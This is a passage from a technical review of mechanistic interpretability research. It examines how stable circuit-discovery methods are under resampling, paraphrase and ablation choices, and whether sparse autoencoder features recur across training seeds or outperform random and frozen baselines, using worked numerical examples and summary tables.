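The estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly with the signal. Suppose the signal is a single number, the output is its square, and the signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The exact score is the change in output, 1 − 9 = −8. EAP multiplies the change in the signal, −2, by the gradient at 3, which is 6, and gets −12. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Here the average is 4, which gives the correct score of −8. In a real network, EAP-IG is still an approximation.

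The cutoff can turn small changes in the scores into large changes in the circuit. In this invented example, a researcher keeps every connection whose average score has a size of at least 0.30:

| Connection | Average score, first sample | Average score, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The first sample gives a circuit with connections A, B and C, and the second gives one with A, B and D. The Jaccard index is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5, although no score changed by more than 0.05 between samples. Two circuits with 20 connections each have an index of 0.82 if they share 18 connections and 0.54 if they share 14.

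### A hundred resamples

Méloux and colleagues studied IOI, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They first calculated exact scores for two of the tasks in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10% of the mean, enough to move connections near the cutoff into or out of the circuit.

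To see how this affects whole circuits, they built 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The circuit error below is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Source of the new data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
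|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, reshuffling the old prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample, while the general mechanism is fairly robust to wording. Their explanation is plausible, especially if the paraphrased datasets kept the same names and years, because sampling noise would then affect all of those datasets alike.

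The comparison has two weaknesses, however. First, the paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with the most stable circuits. On the five combinations of model and task that both averages cover, the bootstrap figure is only 0.43, so the true gap is wider than in the table. Second, the two sets of runs probably differed in something besides how the prompts were varied, such as the size of the circuits or the original prompts. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B had a circuit error of 0.66 in the bootstrap runs but 0.16 in the paraphrase runs, and redrawing prompts from the same pool should not quadruple the error. The results are poor evidence that sampling matters more than wording.

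Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations for which they give bootstrap figures, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold. Its index is 1.00, but under similar settings that circuit consists of a single connection. A fixed threshold also means that a small circuit can fail because one connection changes. The IOI circuits in the Llama models had seven connections under similar settings, and replacing one of them lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75.

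### Other settings, other circuits

Changing the method had larger effects than changing the data. In the instruction-trained Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found circuits with seven variants of the procedure and compared each with the most typical of the seven. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.086 for the greater-than task, where the two circuits shared 3 of their 35 combined connections, and 0.071 for IOI, where they shared 1 of 14.

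These IOI circuits were poor explanations, because their outputs differed from the model's on about 70% of prompts. The five variants that used the same kind of patching selected between 3 and 12 connections, and all had an error of 0.69. The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small, where two IOI circuits with 5 and 20 connections shared one connection and had errors of 0.10 and 0.11. Either very different circuits work equally well, or the error hardly depends on which connections a circuit contains. Measuring the error of an empty circuit would help decide between these.

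Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured may come from small samples or inaccurate approximations, and better methods could reduce that part. Non-identifiability, meaning that no unique circuit exists, would persist even with unlimited data, so they warn against inferring it from the instability.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) later showed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of this variance can be reduced. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the signal changes a lot in one step and little in the next. Suppose a signal rises by 3 in the first step without affecting the output, then by 1 in the second, which raises the output by 1. The true effect is 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and gets 2. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the signal's change in that step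 and gets 1. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

### Earlier warnings about patching and ablation

Zhang and Nanda had already shown in 2023 that such choices matter. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, they corrupted prompts either by adding random noise to the vectors of key words or by replacing those words with similar ones. An influential earlier study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its early-middle MLP blocks. With noise, the effect of these blocks peaked at two to five times the highest value found with word replacement, which produced no clear peak.

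On IOI, the two methods also detected different heads. When the measure was the probability of the correct name, replacing words detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name movers, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers. Noise made one duplicate token head seem harmful, although that head helps on normal prompts. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network in a state that ordinary text never produces, so they recommend replacing words instead. They also recommend measuring the logit difference.

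In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that a finished circuit's score is just as sensitive. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. The 26-head IOI circuit had recovered 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of whole heads with averages at particular token positions. Under other reasonable procedures, the figure rose above 100% or fell below 0%. Ablating connections instead of heads raised it, and ablating at every position lowered it.

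The circuit's score also depended on whether the percentage recovered was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a similar rise for the IOI circuit.

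They also found prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues have since attributed most of these extremes to division by a number close to zero. If the corrupted prompt changes the model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit scores 2,100%, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. This makes the outliers less worrying but does not explain why the typical score shifts with the type of ablation.

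There may be no single correct score for a circuit, as a tiny transformer with a known program shows. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only the position of each character. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing this signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Setting it to zero, however, removes information the network needs. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not when researchers use signals from other inputs. The choice of method depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task, so readers can't tell which question a study answered unless it reports its ablation method.

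### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
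- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits that programmers had built into tiny transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or 50% of the greater-than circuit's, had little effect on faithfulness.

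A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be a good approximation of the model. For example, a circuit that reached 87% of the model's score on every prompt would score below the model in every comparison. In an easier test, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They clearly contain something important, even if they are not the complete and minimal mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

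These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found. The bootstrap adds a check on the discovery procedure, which might have found a different circuit with other prompts.

### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

GPT-2 small usually chose the right name even when Wang and colleagues mentioned Mary twice, although an algorithm that removes repeated names should remove both. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit itself on such prompts, using 200 of each kind:

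| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | New circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit includes the path that carries the signal that "John" is repeated, but no such path for "Mary", because the original prompts repeated only "John". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, which leads the circuit to the right answer. In the full model, several heads detect both repeats, and the conflicting signals lower the score.

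They then looked for circuits that fit the new prompts. Both new circuits used all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. One added 10 connections for the second "Mary", and the other added 20 for the second and third. Their Jaccard indices with the original are 0.92 and 0.85, above the later 0.8 threshold. The search for extra connections started from the original circuit, which makes a high overlap more likely, but a separate check of every head in the model found no new name movers or S-inhibition heads.

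The heads thus generalized to the changed prompts better than the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for them. The new circuits recovered only 77% to 78% of the model's logit difference, and it is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. One clue is that a previous token head attends mainly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

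### One task, several wordings

Later studies looked for a circuit in each prompt separately and found larger differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues did this for 1,000 prompts per task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Circuits for IOI and greater-than also depended on the template, as did circuits in Pythia-160M. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues (2026), using another method, similarly found that IOI prompts fall into families with similar circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

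These results seem to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found for paraphrased prompts. The difference may arise because they averaged scores over a whole dataset. If each dataset mixes several templates, the average can stay the same even though no single prompt uses all of the resulting circuit. Their paraphrases may also have altered the prompts less than a change of template does. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which aims to guarantee that a circuit will not change with the examples, cites a 2025 version of their study as evidence that paraphrasing changes circuits substantially. The averages in the published version do not support a claim that strong.

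Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers every phrasing of a task, because people can phrase it in countless ways, and that changing a model's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on unfamiliar wording. In one case, they used the circuit from one prompt to try to make plural verbs more likely on another, but singular verbs became more likely instead. A single case does not show how often this happens, but it is more informative than low overlap between circuits because it tests what the circuit does.

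Differences between prompts can also be a finding. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits each. He avoided the cutoff by keeping a score for every connection and comparing their rankings across the 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings formed about five families. Problems with the longer number first belonged to a different family from those with the longer number second, and reversing the order sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Someone who understands addition would treat the two alike. A single average circuit would have hidden this weakness, so researchers should not try to remove all variation from their results.

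### Whether a stable core remains

Defenders of circuit analysis can reply that low overlap exaggerates the problem, because the Jaccard index weights vital and trivial connections equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that every analysis might find the same important core and differ only in less important connections, and their data give this some support. They produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. If each circuit were a random set of 100 connections, a given connection would appear in about 0.3% of them. Very few connections appeared in nearly every circuit, though. Méloux and colleagues count seven in more than 80% of the circuits, but their list of frequencies shows only four.

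Other studies also report a core of recurring connections or features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeated circuit discovery on image-recognition transformers with different seeds, and 34.5% of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class of image. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that encode a concept, such as toxicity, on 100 prompts. The features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts connections into core, contingent and noise according to how often they appear under different settings, but it tested this only on short factual prompts in models with one to two billion parameters.

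Recurrence is weak evidence by itself. A method with a consistent bias will select the same wrong connections every time, and a core that recurs may still be too small to perform the task. A convincing test would be to choose the core using one set of samples and settings, then run it alone on prompts and settings not used to choose it. The core should reproduce the behaviour much better than equally large sets of the less stable connections, and removing it should impair the behaviour much more than removing those sets. Swapping the unstable parts of two circuits should have little effect on the behaviour.

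Bayat Makou and colleagues carried out a large part of such a test. They had models copy a word from an earlier sequence and varied only how common the words were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three samples per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits differed in structure, and those for rarer words were larger. These differences alone do not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

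The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped with words from the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the core that most bands shared kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the models used the same computation across bands. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

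A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the same test detected the difference. On the copying task, however, it could miss an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

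Their results also show how an evaluation can hide such differences. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including those the discovery method rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of the circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits that differ in detail can then look equally faithful because the extra connections give them much in common.

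This is the best evidence so far for a stable core, but it covers only changes in word frequency, which are much milder than changes in template. It also comes from a single discovery method, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found the lowest overlaps when they changed the method. Applying the same transfer tests to the template groups of Wu and colleagues would show whether those nearly separate circuits work differently.

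## Whether SAE features recur across training runs and beat random controls

Tracing circuits through SAE features adds a source of variation, because researchers must first train the SAE. Many hoped that a good enough SAE would recover the features the model itself uses. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), those features would have to be unique (every SAE finds the same ones), complete (none are missing) and atomic (none split into smaller parts). The paper calls a set of features with all three properties canonical.

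Researchers retrain an SAE with a different seed to test whether its set of features is unique, and change its dictionary size to test whether the features are complete and atomic. Neither test shows that the features reflect anything the model has learned, so researchers have also trained SAEs on random networks and built SAEs that are partly random themselves.

### Different seeds, different features

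Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed that set the starting weights. The features of an SAE have no natural order, so they first had to pair up the features of two SAEs. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Here is an invented case with two features in each SAE:

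| | Feature X | Feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A with its closest match, X, leaves B with Y and gives an average of 0.50. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, which gives 0.825.

Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates, and again on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each match. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

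Even with nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these "orphan" features had poor explanations, but others were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another SAE responded to letters inside longer, often foreign words. Someone who trains a single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that they would have found with another seed.

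The overlap also depended on the activation function. The SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues use ReLU and a sparsity penalty. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because it keeps the $k$ strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even with similar numbers of active features. Larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

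Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared several SAE designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and hierarchical TopK, which trains one dictionary to work with several values of $k$. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation.

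| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstructed activations more accurately tended to have fewer stable features, but equally accurate designs could differ in stability. JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80, and only 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK.

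The share of features that recur can vary widely between studies of the same layer of the same model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They found that 64% of the features in one SAE had a match in both of the others when $k = 64$. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) also used three seeds on layer 3 of this model, but fewer than 10% of the features in their standard TopK SAEs had a match. Their dictionaries were twice as large, and training length may also have mattered. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. Figures like 30% therefore depend on the particular SAE and its training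 as much as on the model.

Lim and colleagues also found that $k$ had a large effect, with 56% of features stable at $k = 128$ but only 3% at $k = 256$. An activation in this model has only 512 numbers, so a description with 256 active features is hardly sparse. Most features in the $k = 256$ SAEs never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

All the higher figures may be somewhat too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each gave all their SAEs the training data in the same order. As Lim and colleagues point out, this probably makes the features easier to match, and these experiments don't show how many would still match if the order differed.

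### A stable plane with arbitrary axes

A feature that fails to recur could be noise, or the other SAE could have divided the same part of activation space differently. Suppose some activations lie in a plane and can point in any direction within it. One SAE learns three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another learns three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Feature strengths cannot be negative, but either set can still reconstruct every activation in the plane using at most two features. For an activation of length 1 at 30°, the strengths are:

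| SAE | Features used | Strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° and 120° | 1.155 and 0.577 | 1.732 |
| Second | 60° and 300° | 1.155 and 0.577 | 1.732 |

Both reconstructions are exact and equally sparse, so the training objective favors neither set of features. No feature in the first SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the second, so the usual matching rule would find no shared features, even though both sets span the same plane. If the activations pointed only to 0°, 120° or 240°, the objective would favor the first SAE, because it could describe each activation with a single feature.

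Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this situation. They generated activations from 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and another 20 features that all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 features almost perfectly with every seed. The features the SAEs learned in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the plane was much the same in each SAE.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The main directions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for most of the variation among the unstable features in another, almost as much as in the first. But by one measure, the unstable features effectively used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. Sharing such a large region is a much weaker finding than sharing a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also accept that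 their synthetic model doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Unstable features also matter less individually. They are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing them still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words containing "cran", and a typical stable one to expressions of purpose such as "so as to".

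Lim and colleagues checked whether the stable features were an illusion of the same kind, since in a crowded region another SAE might contain a direction that passes the 0.7 threshold but represents something else. They compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched features and at most 0.03 for the second-closest candidate, so the matches respond to the same tokens. Contrary to their expectation, features surrounded by similar ones in their own dictionary were more likely to recur. Using this and five other statistics from a single SAE, they could predict which features would recur, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

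### Attempts to train more stable SAEs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think that pessimism about whether features recur across seeds is premature. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored 0.80 on their measure of consistency, the average cosine between paired features. This score can't be compared directly with the 30% figure, which is a share of features. If 70% of features had a cosine of 0.95 with their partners and the rest had a cosine of 0.45, the average would be 0.80, but 30% of the features would still lack a close counterpart.

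Song and colleagues also rely on a theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. Suppose two dictionaries both reconstruct the data perfectly, using at most $k$ features at a time, and neither can produce the same activation from two different sparse combinations. The theorem guarantees that they are identical apart from the order and scale of their features, provided the data include a suitable set of examples. For a dictionary of $F$ features, the size of this set is

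$$k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, this comes to more than $10^{360}$ examples. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Real SAEs also never reconstruct activations perfectly.

Song and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions. The features that TopK SAEs learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But they gave the TopK SAEs the correct dictionary size and $k$, which nobody knows for a language model. On real activations, Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

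Jedryszek and Crook instead penalized large weights in the SAE. Under a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the proportion of live features (those that had not collapsed during training) that were shared across runs rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699 at $k = 40$. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a small dictionary would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

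Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary one and still explained almost as much variance, which makes this the most encouraging of these attempts. But the further training made some of the chosen features less stable, which suggests that the usual training objective itself favours some features that do not recur.

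### How the dictionary size changes the features

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger SAE just adds features that a smaller one lacks, in which case researchers could keep enlarging it until nothing was missing. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each, and compared them by "stitching", which means inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched one now counts it twice, so researchers can instead replace the similar old features with the new one.

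Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the 768-feature SAE, while the other 879 had a closer match. Features without a close match tended to reduce reconstruction error, so small dictionaries are incomplete. For example, one of these features responded to "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations noticeably worse where the phrase occurred.

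Large dictionaries can also learn combinations of simple features instead of the simple features themselves. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to represent them separately, and describing a blue square then takes two. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler features are closer to what most people would call the basic units.

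To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of an ordinary SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, a language model chose the matching feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features in ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

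The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is partial. An Einstein feature may contain something specific to Einstein that no sum of general features captures, and representing him as a unit could be useful in GPT-2. The experiment is still evidence against the claim that larger SAEs converge on indivisible features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

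### SAEs trained on random transformers

Researchers often defend an SAE by showing that its features are easy to explain. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this defence on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. In one version they also randomized the token embeddings, and in another they kept the trained ones. As a control that ought to fail, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, which left an SAE little consistent structure to find.

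A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE and used it to judge whether marked tokens really activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. The scores did not reflect how the features differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to an increasing variety of tokens, but in the randomized models they mostly kept responding to one or a few.

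An obvious objection is that a random network passes on structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues set out the argument themselves. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of features, such as which word is present, and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

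The list $\mathbf{z}$ is as sparse as before and only the directions have changed, so an SAE can still find the features. The toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make some inputs look sparser, but they do not show which effect explains the results.

These SAEs may therefore describe the random networks accurately. But like the sentiment probe's accuracy on random BERT, a good explanation score is not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score cannot show whether SAEs find more in trained models.

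Recurrence across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, leaving mostly unstable ones, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many of those features still had high explanation scores. Recurrence therefore depends on structure that training the language model put into its activations. Only interventions could establish a causal role, as Lim and colleagues note of their own matches.

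### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs activate a feature, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
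- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the feature directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting direction.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four measures. Besides explained variance, they measured how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from an explanation. Sparse probing tests how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as the score for guessing. Causal editing tests whether changing some features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. These are the results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that averages the limit $k$ over a batch, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

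| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize these results by saying that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder achieved the scores for interpretability and causal editing, and the frozen decoder achieved the one for probing.

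The explanation score is less surprising than it looks, because an explanation describes when a feature activates. That depends on the encoder, which the soft-frozen SAE trains without restriction. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The probing result is more troubling for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with 73,728 features will contain some that happen to predict almost any concept. But the directions were not completely random, because the researchers drew them to have the same overall spread as real activations. When they drew directions uniformly instead, the frozen decoder scored 0.67.

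The frozen decoder's 0.55 for causal editing is also weaker than it seems, because an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The measure averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others. Across three layers of two models, fully trained SAEs significantly beat the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, with only three seeds each. Training clearly improves these scores, but often by less than researchers assumed when they cited such scores as evidence for an SAE.

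### Whether a soft-frozen direction is still random

Much of the case against SAEs rests on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether its directions count as random. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows it to turn by up to 37°. If it starts as (1, 0), it can move to (0.8, 0.6), where the second axis stands for any perpendicular direction that training favours. Its cosine with that favoured direction is then 0.6, about 30 times the typical cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

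Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than $10^{-315}$, so a soft-frozen SAE almost certainly can't match a given feature exactly. This does not rule out the partial alignment just described.

The paper's results with stricter limits suggest that this partial alignment accounts for much of the effect. The second column below gives the largest possible cosine between a vector and a target perpendicular to its starting direction.

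| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a target | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions turn by just 18° (second row) provides most of the gain in explained variance and causal editing. Because that turn is learned, the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a partly trained SAE than as a random one. Its success shows that causal editing needs only roughly correct directions. Sparse probing barely changes with the limit on turning, which fits the idea that it mostly reflects the encoder and dictionary size.

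Korznikov and colleagues propose that ordinary SAEs are similarly "lazy" and reconstruct activations by making small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5% of training, while the directions were still close to their starting points. But recurrence across seeds suggests that many features eventually move much further. Suppose two SAEs start a feature from unrelated random directions and both turn it towards the same target as far as the soft-frozen limit allows. Each feature then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the target, so their cosine with each other is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. To reach 0.7, both would have to turn until their cosine with their starting directions was about 0.55. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48% of the features in a 65,536-feature TopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B recurred in nearly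 every run, so these features cannot be slightly adjusted random directions. By the same arithmetic, soft-frozen SAEs should mostly fail a seed test, which was not among Korznikov and colleagues' four measures.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

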